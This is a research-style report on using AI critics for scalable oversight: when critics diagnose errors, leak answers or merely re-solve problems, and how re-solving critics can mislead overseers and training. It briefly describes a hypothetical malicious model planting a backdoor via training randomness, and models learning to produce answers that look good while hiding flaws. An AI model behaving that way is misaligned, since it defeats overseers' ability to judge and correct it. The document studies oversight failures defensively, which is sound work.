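# Critics that succeed by solving the problem, and what they are worth for oversight

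## Why oversight plans rely on critics

Scalable oversight is the problem of judging work that the judge could not have produced. It arises in training chatbots, which developers do partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. The method is about as reliable as its raters. Most people can rate a short summary, but hardly anyone can spot every bug in a codebase or every factual error in a long essay, the two examples in OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022). If the raters miss an error, the wrong answer gets the same reward as a right one. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues warn in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) that a model trained on such ratings might learn to give answers that look good to the evaluator but have systematic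 flaws that the evaluator's own biases hide.

Several proposals use other models to help with the judging. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. In recursive reward modelling, people rate difficult work with help from models that have already learned easier rating tasks. The simplest proposal, and the subject of this report, is the critic, a model that reads a problem and a candidate answer and writes down what is wrong with the answer.

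### Generator, critic and overseer

Suppose a woman in Lisbon asks a chatbot for the cheapest train journey that gets her to Warsaw by Friday noon. The chatbot, which is the generator, returns a list of six trains with times and fares. The woman is the overseer. She has to decide whether to buy the tickets, but she doesn't know the railways of five countries. She gives her request and the list to a second model, the critic, which replies that the train into Lyon arrives at 14:20 and the train out of Lyon leaves at 14:05. She looks up the two times, confirms the error, and passes the comment to the generator, which produces a refinement, a revised list that puts her on a later train.

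Saunders and colleagues write the same arrangement as a set of tasks. With Q for the question, A for the answer and C for the critique, the generator's task is Q → A, the critic's is Q, A → C, and refinement is Q, A, C → A. They add a second kind of refinement, Q, A → A, in which the model tries to improve an answer without a critique. A model sometimes improves an answer just by trying again, so only the difference between the two revisions shows what the critique contributed. Another task, Q, A, C → yes or no, is to judge whether a critique is valid and helpful. In the train example, the woman did this herself using a timetable.

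The critic does not need to be more capable than the generator. Saunders and colleagues trained one model on all the tasks together, so that any knowledge the generator had of a mistake would also be available to the critic. They hoped that a critic of equal ability could still help a person notice flaws, though it is not obvious why it would.

### The premise that evaluation is easier than generation

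The usual reason given for relying on critics is that finding fault is easier than doing the work. Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) makes this case at greatest length, under the heading "Evaluation is easier than generation". Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI at the time, calls this a very general property that holds across many domains. He concludes that people with AI help keep an advantage over AI generators of similar ability, and that a laboratory can let models produce alignment research while its staff concentrate on judging the results.

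He was more cautious in an interview with 80,000 Hours, where he said that the premise holds "for a lot of tasks that we care about, including alignment research". In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk that the research organisation FAR.AI published, he described the premise as the common theme of the various ideas for scalable oversight.

Leike's post gives examples from several areas of life in which evaluating something is easier than producing it. Football fans who could never play professionally can tell who is winning, buyers compare smartphones they could not build, and employers judge their staff in a small fraction of the time the staff spend working. He also gives an example in which evaluation is hard. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot test a pill without laboratory equipment and, as one would expect, the market is full of pills that do not contain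 what the label claims.

His best numbers are from peer review. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews at three hours each take 12. When the conference ran an experiment on its own reviewing, two committees agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions. With an acceptance rate of around one in four, they would have agreed 62.5% of the time by chance (0.25² + 0.75²). Agreement also doesn't show that the decisions were correct, since both committees can miss the same flaw. Still, 12 hours of reviewing per paper produced more agreement than chance, which gives his view some support.

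The formal version of the premise comes from complexity theory. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Leike notes that most computer scientists believe the two classes differ. If they do, some problems are quick to check but slow to solve. Saunders and colleagues drew an analogy between scalable oversight and complexity theory in 2022, and one of their test tasks, 3-SAT, illustrates it. The solver gets a list of clauses such as "a or not-b or c" and must find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause. Fifty variables have 2⁵⁰ possible assignments, about 10¹⁵. Checking one assignment against 200 clauses takes at most 600 look-ups, and the critic only has to name one clause that fails.

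This supports less than the slogan claims. If a problem is in NP, a proposed solution can be checked quickly, but there may be no quick way to check a claim that no solution exists, or that no better one does. And few requests to chatbots come with a list of clauses to check.

The other often-cited statement of the premise is also dated by now. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) introduced CriticGPT, a critic built on GPT-4 that caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did. They write that RLHF exploits the fact that evaluating AI output is "typically faster and easier for humans than the demonstration of ideal output", then predict that models will soon reach the point where even seasoned experts cannot reliably assess their output. They therefore treat the premise as a fact about people that will soon stop being true, and the critic as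 a way to keep it true for longer.

Two different comparisons are easily confused here. Leike compares judging an answer with producing one. The "key assumption" that Saunders and colleagues state compares judging the assistant's work with judging the original answer, and their example is that "verifying a bug in code is easier than finding bugs". This second comparison is very plausible. The woman in Lisbon needed two look-ups to confirm the missed connection. But it covers only the overseer's work once a critique exists, not how the critic produced the critique. A critic might find a bug by reading the program closely, or by writing the whole program again and seeing where the two versions differ. These methods place very different demands on the critic, even though the overseer's job is equally light in both cases.

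### Where the premise fails

Leike lists exceptions, in which checking something is harder than producing it. Anyone can write their own signature, but it is hard to tell whether a given squiggle is genuine. It is also easy to encrypt a picture of a dog, but close to impossible to recognise the resulting data as an encrypted dog. A less artificial exception comes from work on debate. A fast statistical test can establish, to any practical standard, that a large number is prime. But refuting a false claim of primality in a debate means finding a divisor, which is far harder than running the test. Leike replies that a model could explain the test to people, who could then accept its result as evidence. He grants that this will not work for every task, because a model might have a reliable hunch for which it can offer no evidence at all. In that case, he would discard the work whether or not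 it was right, and accept the loss.

Two of Leike's caveats bear more directly on critics. The first is that an answer built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than an honest one. In his hypothetical example, a malicious model writes training code that plants a backdoor by controlling only the randomness during training, and a reviewer who has never heard of the trick will miss it.

The second caveat is about feedback from the world, which most of Leike's examples have plenty of. The football fan has a scoreboard, and the phone buyer can hold the phone. Leike asks whether evaluating code is still easier than writing it when the evaluator isn't allowed to run it, for instance because it might contain a trojan. He thinks it could then be easier to rewrite the code from scratch than to find a hidden flaw, and he mentions Rice's theorem, which rules out any general procedure for deciding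 what a program will do from its text. The best-known advocate of the premise therefore allows that, for an important class of work, the easiest way to check it may be to redo it.

### The 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians faced the oversight problem at full scale in October 2026. OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 of its manuscripts on October 6, grouped into 372 families of related results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Many came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. OpenAI said that some results without a Lean version could contain issues, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

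Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three less than 24 hours after the release. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones, and that OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts. In late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to the repository's own figure, cited in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A result with a Lean version still needs some human checking. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study by Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team, who found that the Lean code for OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes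 proof does not correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code reflects a different solution.

It is unclear how much to worry about the remainder. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *New Math from OpenAI* that the checking must have been pretty good, because plenty of mathematicians would love to find a mistake and few mistakes have surfaced. This argument has some merit, but it is weaker where experts cannot follow the text. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) reports that a senior colleague of its mathematician author tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

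The same writer did what an overseer with a critic would do, and asked another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about one of the high-profile results. The model's verdict was "a serious hallucination". That may be correct, but the verdict as quoted doesn't identify a faulty step, so a reader who cannot judge the proof cannot judge the verdict either. The sign error is a much better kind of finding, because anyone who can follow the line in question can confirm it, even if they could not have proved the theorem themselves.

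### What happens if the critic has to solve the problem

As with the sign error, the critic could point out the missed connection in Lyon without knowing any journey to Warsaw that works. But the woman asked for the cheapest journey. Suppose every connection works, but the tickets cost 340 euros when she could have travelled for 210. The list of trains doesn't show this. To object, the critic has to search the fares and find a cheaper journey, which is the task the generator failed at. If the critic is good at this, she could have asked it for the journey in the first place. If it searches no better than the generator did, it will probably find no problem, and she will assume the journey is the cheapest.

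Two of the test tasks used by Saunders and colleagues show the same contrast. In 3-SAT, the critic checks the clauses in order until it finds one that the proposed assignment doesn't satisfy, so it never needs to find a satisfying assignment itself. When the task is adding two six-digit numbers, the critique has to name a wrong digit and give its correct value, so the critic must do the sum at least as far as that digit.

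Real work contains both kinds of error, and nobody can tell from the premise alone which kind a given critic is catching. A model that scores well at finding flaws may be reading answers closely, or it may be solving the problems itself and comparing answers. These methods are hard to distinguish on problems the model can solve. But a critic that finds errors only by solving the problem can't help with problems it can't solve, which are the ones where the overseer most needs help.

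## Diagnosing an error, leaking the answer and re-solving the problem

Suppose a generator is asked how many positive integers up to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. It finds 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, adds them, and answers 53. The correct answer is 47. The generator counted six numbers twice (15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90) because they are multiples of both 3 and 5.

Four critics read this answer, and all of them reject it:

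- One writes that 15 is a multiple of both 3 and 5, so the generator has counted it twice.
- One writes that the answer is 47.
- One works out 47 without showing it, finds that 47 and 53 differ, and then picks a step to blame. It writes that the count of multiples of 3 is too high. This is false, because 3 × 33 = 99 and the next multiple is over 100.
- One also works out its own answer, but it stops at 99, misses the number 100 and gets 46. It writes that 53 is wrong. It would have rejected 47 too.

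An overseer who sees only the verdicts can't tell these critics apart, and would probably call all four of them good at the job.

### What the terms mean

A diagnosis is feedback that identifies what is wrong with the given answer and why, and that a critic could write without knowing the correct final answer. For example, a critic could write "You have counted 15 twice" without knowing how many other numbers the generator counted twice.

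The number 15 is also a witness, which *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines as an object that certifies an error and that a verifier can check using only a local excerpt of the answer. Checking this one takes two divisions and proves that the true count is at most 52. The paper's verifier has a limited budget and can rule upheld, rejected or unresolved. It must never uphold an invalid witness, so an upheld witness proves that the answer is wrong. If no critic produces one, the answer may still contain an error that those critics missed. The paper also concedes that some work lacks witnesses, such as subjective judgments, or claims that something exists when nobody has constructed it.

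A critic can diagnose an error without giving a witness, meaning evidence that the overseer can check. If a critic correctly says "You have added the sizes of two overlapping sets", an overseer who doesn't see the overlap has nothing to check. An input on which a program fails is a witness, because it proves that there is a bug, but it may give no hint of the cause.

A solution leak is feedback that contains the correct answer, or enough of it that the generator only has to copy it. "The answer is 47" is an obvious leak, and "your total is 6 too high" is hardly any better. Whether feedback leaks also depends on what the generator has already written. In one variant of the training method in *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the critic removes feedback that contains the reference answer only if the student's solution does not already contain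 that answer.

Leaks matter when feedback is measured by its effects, because a generator that copies the leaked answer, 47, has improved its answer without using any criticism. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026) excludes answer-leaking feedback for this reason. The main conclusion held after the exclusion, but two of the five differences between types of feedback were no longer statistically significant.

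A critic re-solves when it works the problem itself and reaches a verdict by comparing answers. A critic that only re-solves accepts if its own answer, s, equals the generator's final answer, a, and rejects otherwise, so the generator's reasoning doesn't affect the verdict. The critic that got 46 would accept 46 from any generator, however bad the reasoning, and reject the correct answer.

### How the critic reached its verdict, and what it wrote

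Whether feedback is a diagnosis or a leak is a fact about its text. Whether the critic re-solved is a fact about how it reached its verdict. It is easy to run the two together, because the obvious way to end up writing "the answer is 47" is to have solved the problem. But all four combinations are possible:

| | The feedback is a diagnosis | The feedback leaks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The critic examined the generator's working | "15 is on both lists, so you counted it twice." | "You counted six numbers twice, so the answer is 53 − 6 = 47." |
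| The critic solved the problem and compared | "You shouldn't have added the two counts." (It had already worked out 47.) | "The answer is 47." |

*Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example of a critique that both diagnoses an error and leaks the answer. A woman buys two packs of four razors. A pack costs $4, the second pack is free, and she has a $2 coupon. The generator charged her for both packs and got 75 cents a razor. The critique objected that the second pack is free, which is a diagnosis, then worked out the correct price of 25 cents, which is a leak. The critic didn't necessarily re-solve the problem to get this answer. It could have found the one bad step and carried the correction through to the end.

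The lower left cell of the table is the most troublesome because a critic that re-solves the problem can write feedback with no trace of its own answer. In the counting example, the critic that privately computed 47 blamed the wrong step, and an overseer could catch this by multiplying 3 by 33. If the critic had correctly blamed the addition by luck, its feedback could have matched, word for word, that of a critic that had noticed the number 15 and never computed a total, and nobody could tell from the text which method had produced it.

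There is some evidence that critics reach right verdicts without sound explanations. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, had graduate students grade a model's critiques of solutions to competition mathematics problems. The verdict was right in 81.3% of cases, but 26.0% of all the critiques combined a right verdict with a poor analysis, meaning that the critique missed the true error in a wrong solution or found an imaginary one in a correct solution. Nearly a third of the right verdicts therefore lacked a sound explanation. Re-solving would produce this pattern, but so would luck, since a verdict has only two possible values and a random guess is right half the time.

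Tang and colleagues also prompted a second model to disqualify any critique that solves the problem before commenting, or that points out an error and then avoids it by substituting a new solution. Experts reviewed a sample of 100 critiques and found that 98% complied with the required format. But compliance with the format is little evidence of how a critic reached its judgment. One of the critics tested, OpenAI's o1-mini, hides its reasoning from the reader, and a model that works out the answer in hidden reasoning and then writes an orderly step-by-step critique would pass.

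*The Critique of Critique* (2024) marks down the most blatant cases. On its scale, a critique that tries to answer the question itself, regardless of what the given answer contains, gets 3 out of 7, in the same band as critiques that reach the wrong verdict. The penalty seems reasonable, but it can only apply to re-solving that shows in the text. Masking or penalising leaks has the same limit, because deleting "47" from the feedback doesn't change how the critic reached its verdict.

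### How published work defines answer leakage

Definitions of answer leakage vary a lot, so a leak rate means very little without its definition. Many of the definitions come from research on tutoring, where the fear is that a student will copy instead of learning. The narrowest, in *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025), counts a leak when the final answer appears verbatim in a hint, which happened in about 8% of cases for the worse of its tutor models and around 2% for its main one. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) masks the final answer when it appears in full and leaves intermediate steps alone. A judge prompt in *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) also counts equivalent values as leaks, but explicitly allows methods, strategies and partial set-ups. The rubric of *EduFair-Bench* (2026) counts even part of the answer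 or a key intermediate result, so a tutor who writes "20 + 4" has leaked the answer to 2 × 12. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (Kadir, 2026) goes further and includes narrowing the search so much that the learner no longer constructs the key step. *Leaks by Installments* (2026) judges disclosure by how much of a solution the learner could reconstruct, and keeps a record across sessions because a student can ask for a worked "practice" version of the same exercise with different numbers. The advice "subtract the six multiples of 15" would pass the filter in *Feedback Friction* but would almost certainly count as a leak under EduFair-Bench's rubric.

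### Hard cases

#### Yes-or-no questions

If the question were instead whether more than 50 positive integers up to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5, the generator would answer yes, because it counted 53. Any critic that rejected this would reveal that the correct answer is no, regardless of how it reached its verdict or how carefully it worded it.

A rejection reveals less about the right answer when there are more possible answers. If n answers are equally likely, finding the right one takes log₂ n bits of information, where one bit is the information from a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Ruling out one answer supplies log₂(n/(n − 1)) bits. With two options, that is the full 1 bit needed, so a bare "wrong" gives away the answer. With four, it is about 0.42 of the 2 bits needed, which is a partial leak. In the original counting question, if every total from 0 to 100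 were equally likely, rejecting 53 would supply about 0.014 of the 6.7 bits needed, which is practically nothing.

Repeated feedback can reveal the answer, though. If a solver has three different options rejected on a four-option question, only the correct one remains. Jiang and colleagues worried about this because their solvers got up to ten attempts and some of their tests were multiple choice. The solvers mostly failed to exploit it. They often stayed with one or two options over several rounds, even after feedback that those options were wrong.

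A diagnosis still adds something on a yes-or-no question, because it gives a reason that the overseer can check. But the critic may need more evidence. Correcting the double count of 15 alone lowers the generator's total from 53 to 52, which is still more than 50. The critic has to point out three double-counted numbers, say 15, 30 and 45, to show that "yes" is wrong.

#### A bug of one character

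Now suppose the generator writes a program that takes a limit as input and counts the qualifying integers up to that limit. The loop should continue while n <= limit, but the generator has written n < limit. For a limit of 100, the program returns 46.

A critic that writes "Your loop stops before it reaches the limit" has diagnosed an error, and it can do so after reading one line. The comment also leaks the answer, because the generator only has to add an equals sign. When the fix is this small, naming the error also reveals the fix, so it would be unfair to penalize the critic for the leak.

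The critic could instead give a witness, an input on which the program fails, without naming the fault. For example, it could point out that for a limit of 5 the program returns 1, although both 3 and 5 qualify. This leaks much less of the repair. The critic still has to know the right output for a limit of 5, so it has to solve a very small instance of the problem, but that is much easier than solving the large one.

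#### Advice to change the method

Suppose the program is correct but the limit is 10¹⁸. At a billion integers a second, the loop would run for about 32 years. A critic that writes "This is far too slow" has diagnosed the error, and the arithmetic supports the diagnosis. If it adds "Find the number of multiples of 3 and of 5 by division, then subtract the multiples of 15", it has given most of a solution. Critics of code and mathematics are likely to write both together, and there is no natural boundary between them.

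Kadir offers a scale of five levels for how much a tutor discloses, instead of a single cutoff. At the lowest level, the tutor only prompts the learner for the next step. At the second, the tutor sets up a subgoal. At the third, the tutor states a concept without applying it to the numbers in the problem, such as "Adding the sizes of two overlapping sets counts the overlap twice." At the fourth, the tutor names a procedure that the learner must carry out, such as "subtract the multiples of 15." At the highest, the tutor gives a worked answer.

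Between diagnosing an error and leaking the answer, a critic can suggest a fix, and this can matter a great deal. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared feedback with and without suggested fixes. Its standard critic had access to the correct answer, and it pointed to the earliest critical error and suggested a fix without revealing the final answer. In a second condition, the feedback only identified the error. On 126 graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, started at 10.3% correct. After nine rounds of ordinary conversational feedback, it reached 46.0% with suggested fixes but only 15.9% without them. The difference was smaller on hard competition mathematics, where Gemma-3-4B, an even smaller model, rose from 49.2% to 82.8% with fixes and to 67.0% without. Some of the gain without fixes must come from having more attempts.

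These generators are weak, and a stronger one might do much more with a diagnosis alone. Still, Choi and colleagues count feedback as leaking only if it explicitly reveals the correct answer, so all of this feedback counts as leak-free. On the science questions, most of the improvement depended on the part of the feedback that supplied some of the solution.

#### Solving one step in order to check it

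Every check involves some solving. Even the critic that noticed 15 had to divide it by 3 and by 5. *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which trains a critic to go through a solution and find the first wrong step, has a harder example. The problem is to find the least perfect square that is the sum of four consecutive positive even integers. The generator labels the integers x, x + 2, x + 4 and x + 6, sets their sum, 4x + 12, equal to y², and writes that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4.

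To test the claim, the critic derives the condition itself. It shows that y must be even, writes y = 2k, and gets x = k² − 3. It concludes that y only has to be even and that the generator's condition is too strong. Yang and colleagues mark the step as an error and present this as a successful critique.

The generator's argument skips a step, but its claim is true. The integers are even, so x is even, so k² − 3 is even and k must be odd. Then y = 2k leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so y − 2 and y + 2 are both multiples of 4. The critic forgot that x is even. Anyone who followed its condition and forgot the same thing would take y = 4 and get 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 instead of the correct 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 36. Like the critic that got 46, but on a single step, this one worked something out itself, made a mistake, and rejected a true statement because it didn't match.

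How much of the problem a critic must re-solve depends partly on what the generator writes. If the generator had written only "53", with no working, the critic could not point out that 15 was counted twice. It could still refute the answer by listing 48 integers up to 100 that are divisible by neither 3 nor 5, since at most 52 could then qualify. But only 53 integers up to 100 are divisible by neither, so a critic that has listed 48 of them has practically solved the problem. Alternatively, the critic could object that the answer shows no working. Marro and colleagues allow this objection, which they call an obscurity claim, and a critic can make it without any idea how to solve the problem.

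### Which distinctions survive

Feedback can diagnose an error and leak the solution at the same time. How much it leaks depends on the number of possible answers, the size of the repair and what the generator already has. It is therefore better to ask how much of the solution feedback gives away than whether it leaks.

The distinction between feedback with a witness and feedback without one holds up much better. It depends on the overseer, since a witness that a number theorist can check in a minute may be useless to someone else. But a given overseer with a given amount of time either can or can't confirm the flaw, and if she can, it doesn't matter to her how the critic found it. The witness is just as good if the critic computed 47, saw that it differed from 53, and only then went back over the working and noticed the 15.

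Critics can re-solve more or less of a problem, but whether a critic would have reached its verdict without a final answer of its own is a yes-or-no question. The critic that noticed 15 straight away would have, but one that went back to look only because 47 and 53 differed would not, even though the two may write identical feedback. Only the critic that reads the working can still help on a question it can't solve.

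## The argument, premise by premise

The case against relying on critics that re-solve runs as follows:

1. Overseers want critics for problems they cannot solve themselves, and eventually for problems that no available model can solve.
2. Some critics find errors only by re-solving.
3. On a critic's unsolved set, the problems it does not solve on its own, re-solving carries no signal about whether the candidate answer is right.
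4. So a critic that only re-solves adds nothing on its unsolved set, and a high score on problems it can solve is no evidence that it will help on problems it can't.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise needs some qualification. In particular, the claim that re-solving the problem carries no signal slightly overstates the critic's value.

### Problems beyond the overseer

Overseers already want help with answers that they can't judge, or that would be too expensive to judge. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests critics on 200 model-written solutions to recent olympiad-level problems. Grading the solutions took over 500 hours of human labour, or about two and a half hours each, even though the graders had the official solutions. A training run needs a verdict on every solution it samples, and nobody could pay people to grade them all this carefully.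 For an open problem such as the Riemann hypothesis, which Pandit and colleagues mention, graders would have no official solution to consult.

A critic may be able to solve a problem that is too hard for the overseer, though, and its solution then gives the overseer information she lacked. If a critic finds the woman in Lisbon the 210-euro journey, that is useful to her even though the critic did the generator's whole job to find it. Re-solving is a good way to check answers to problems that are hard for the overseer and easy for the critic.

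Critics that re-solve the problem become less reliable when the generator is more capable than they are. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) graded models on multiple-choice questions using another model's answers as the answer key, so the judge relied entirely on re-solving. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated models more accurate than itself, because it couldn't credit a right answer to a question it had got wrong.

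The phrase "problems that no available model can solve" is also ambiguous, because the available models may or may not include the generator. If they do, every candidate answer is wrong, and an overseer who knew that could reject them all without reading them. She might still want to know how an answer fails, but she wouldn't need a verdict. Verdicts matter most when the generator sometimes solves problems that the critic never can, as when an unreleased model writes a proof that no other model could have found.

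### Critics that find errors only by re-solving

It is fairly easy to catch a critic re-solving the problem it was asked to judge. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge each other's answers without a reference answer, and they print some of the judgments. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers. Bob chooses from six balls, two of which share a colour, and the bags end up with the same contents if he moves either of those two, so the probability is 1/3. The generator gave this answer. GPT-4o, as the critic, agreed that the generator had correctly found six outcomes and two favourable ones, but then wrote that the correct probability was 1/5 and rejected the answer.

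On a logic question, another critic, Qwen2.5-72B, found the generator's reasoning mostly correct but rejected the answer, "Uncertain", because the critic's own answer was "No". According to the answer key, "Uncertain" was correct.

Zhou and colleagues also had a model look for this pattern in a large sample of GPT-4o's judgments. On hard problems, the model found a mistake in the critic's own solving in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections. That is a large share, but the definition of solving is broad. It includes any statement of what is true about the problem, so even "15 is a multiple of both 3 and 5" might qualify. Mistakes in solving don't explain the other 61% of wrongful rejections.

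The word "only" in the premise is much harder to establish. In another example from Zhou and colleagues, two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The answer is 26/36, because two odd primes give an even sum and so does 2 + 2. A weak generator listed the cases correctly, then mistakenly added in the odd sums and concluded that the sum was certain to be even. Qwen2.5-72B caught the contradiction and worked out the right answer. When GPT-4o was the generator, it left out 2 + 2 and answered 25/36, and Qwen2.5-72B approved every step. A pure re-solver that could get 26/36 would have rejected 25/36 without reading the working. This critic seems to have read the working and accepted it, so it isn't a pure re-solver, though a pure re-solver would have done better here.

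Whether a critic has to re-solve the problem also depends on the task. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. Critics helped most with Sudoku, 3-SAT and school mathematics. They helped less with factual questions, where checking an answer, such as the year a treaty was signed, takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it.

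Lu and colleagues write that checking a matrix product offers no shortcut like the one for Sudoku. There is a smaller shortcut, Freivalds' algorithm, which multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random vector of zeros and ones and compares the results. This takes far fewer operations than redoing the product, and each test exposes a wrong product at least half the time. So a critic may re-solve the problem because it fails to find the faster check.

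A task's rules can also remove most of the danger of re-solving. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a critic that rejects a program for giving wrong output must submit an input meant to make the program fail, without seeing the official tests or the reference solution. The critic can run code, so it could still write its own solution and look for inputs on which the two programs disagree. But if its own solution is wrong, the original program will handle the submitted input correctly, and the rejection will fail the check.

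### What a match is worth

A simple model shows how much signal re-solving the problem provides. The model and its numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose a problem has one correct final answer. Let s be the critic's solve rate, the chance that it gets this answer on its own. Let m be the chance that a wrong answer from the critic matches a wrong candidate, meaning the critic and the generator have made the same mistake. As before, the critic accepts a candidate only if it matches the critic's own answer.

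If the candidate is correct, the critic accepts it whenever it solves the problem, so its acceptance rate on correct answers is s. If the candidate is wrong, the critic accepts it only when it fails to solve the problem (probability 1 − s) and lands on the same wrong answer (probability m). Its rejection rate on wrong answers is therefore 1 − (1 − s)m. Adding the two rates and subtracting 1 gives

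J = s − (1 − s)m.

This is the rate at which the critic accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, which statisticians call Youden's index. A perfect critic has a J of 1. A critic that tosses a coin has a J of 0, and so does one that rejects everything. If J is negative, the critic accepts wrong answers more readily than right ones. With m = 0.2:

| Solve rate s | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | J |
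|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 98% | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 90% | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 82% | −0.08 |
| 0 | 0% | 80% | −0.20 |

On the unsolved set, where s = 0, the critic never accepts a correct answer, so every answer it accepts is wrong. Believing its verdicts is therefore worse than ignoring them. J would be zero only if the critic never made the same mistake as the generator.

The critic still rejects 80% of wrong answers on problems it can't solve, but it does so by rejecting nearly everything. Given 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, it rejects all 50 correct ones and 40 of the wrong ones. Anyone who tested it on wrong answers alone would miss this, and would rank it below a critic that rejects every answer.

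An overseer who knew that the critic couldn't solve a problem could treat its verdict as evidence for the opposite. An acceptance would prove the answer wrong, and a rejection would raise the chance that it was right from 50% to 56% (50 out of 90). But she can't tell from the critic's verdicts which problems it can't solve.

A negative J does more damage when a procedure relies on the critic's verdicts. One common procedure is to sample answers from the generator until the critic accepts one. Lu and colleagues note that, in the long run, the accuracy of this procedure equals the critic's precision, meaning the share of accepted answers that are correct. They define verifier gain as this precision minus the generator's own accuracy. In the simple model, if the generator is right half the time, a re-solver with s = 0.5 raises accuracy from 50% to 83%. One with s = 0.1 lowers it to 36%, and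 one with s = 0 lowers it to zero.

Training on the verdicts is also risky. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse a form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer's reward with the average reward for a group of answers to the same problem. If p is the share of bad answers, η the learning rate and σ(p) the standard deviation of the rewards, their equation is

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ(p)) · p²(1 − p)².

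Everything on the right except J and the minus sign is positive, so the sign of J decides whether the generator gets better or worse. If J is above zero, bad answers eventually disappear, and a noisier critic only slows this, but if J is below zero, bad answers take over. Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards, and its accuracy rose when J was above zero and fell when J was below zero, as predicted. They corrupted the rewards at random, whereas a re-solver's mistakes are not random. On its unsolved set, a re-solver rewards only its own wrong answers, so the generator would presumably learn to give those.

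Zhou and colleagues found a negative J with real critics, which did worse than chance on hard reasoning questions, many with three or four options. They explain this by a strategy they call "solve-and-match". A critic that never finds the right option never accepts a correct answer. With three options, it rejects half of the wrong answers, those where it picked the other wrong option. This is the simple model with s = 0 and m = 0.5, which gives a J of −0.5.

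#### Partly solved problems

A critic rarely has a solve rate of exactly zero, and it doesn't need a high one for J to be positive. J is positive whenever s > (1 − s)m, or equivalently s > m/(1 + m). With m = 0.2, the threshold is one in six, and a critic that solves a problem only three times in ten has a J of 0.16. A re-solver can therefore be of some use on problems it usually gets wrong. If Rad and colleagues are right, even a small positive J is enough to train on, given time.

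A critic can also solve part of a problem. Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the critic gets each step right 80% of the time. It gets all ten right only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), so as a pure re-solver it has a J of about −0.07. Now suppose it redoes each step from the generator's previous line and flags every step where it disagrees. If the solution has one bad step, the critic will flag it at least 80% of the time. It will also raise about two false objections to a correct solution, so its overall verdict is still poor. But if the overseer can check any single step herself, she can discard the false objections and keep the true ones. Together they reject at least 80% of wrong solutions and accept all the correct ones, which gives a J of at least 0.8, even though the critic solves the whole problem only 11% of the time.

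*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) splits the work similarly. An error proposer lists possible errors, aiming to include at least one real, fatal error for as many wrong solutions as possible. An error validator then checks each proposed error separately. The paper's results suggest that this narrower check is easier than judging a whole solution.

Step-by-step checking fails if the flaw isn't in any step, as with the 340-euro itinerary.

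#### Agreement between solvers

If two people add up a column of figures separately and get the same total, the total is probably right. A match with a re-solver, even a weak one, is also evidence that the candidate is correct if and only if J is positive, because a match has probability s if the candidate is correct and (1 − s)m if it is wrong. The strength of the evidence depends heavily on m. Suppose the candidate has an even chance of being right and matches the answer of a critic that solves such problems 10% of the time. The match raises the candidate's chance of being right to 92% if m is 0.01, but lowers it to 36% if m is 0.2.

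Even when there are many possible answers, m may not be tiny, because mistakes aren't random. People who forget about the overlap in the counting problem will all get 53.

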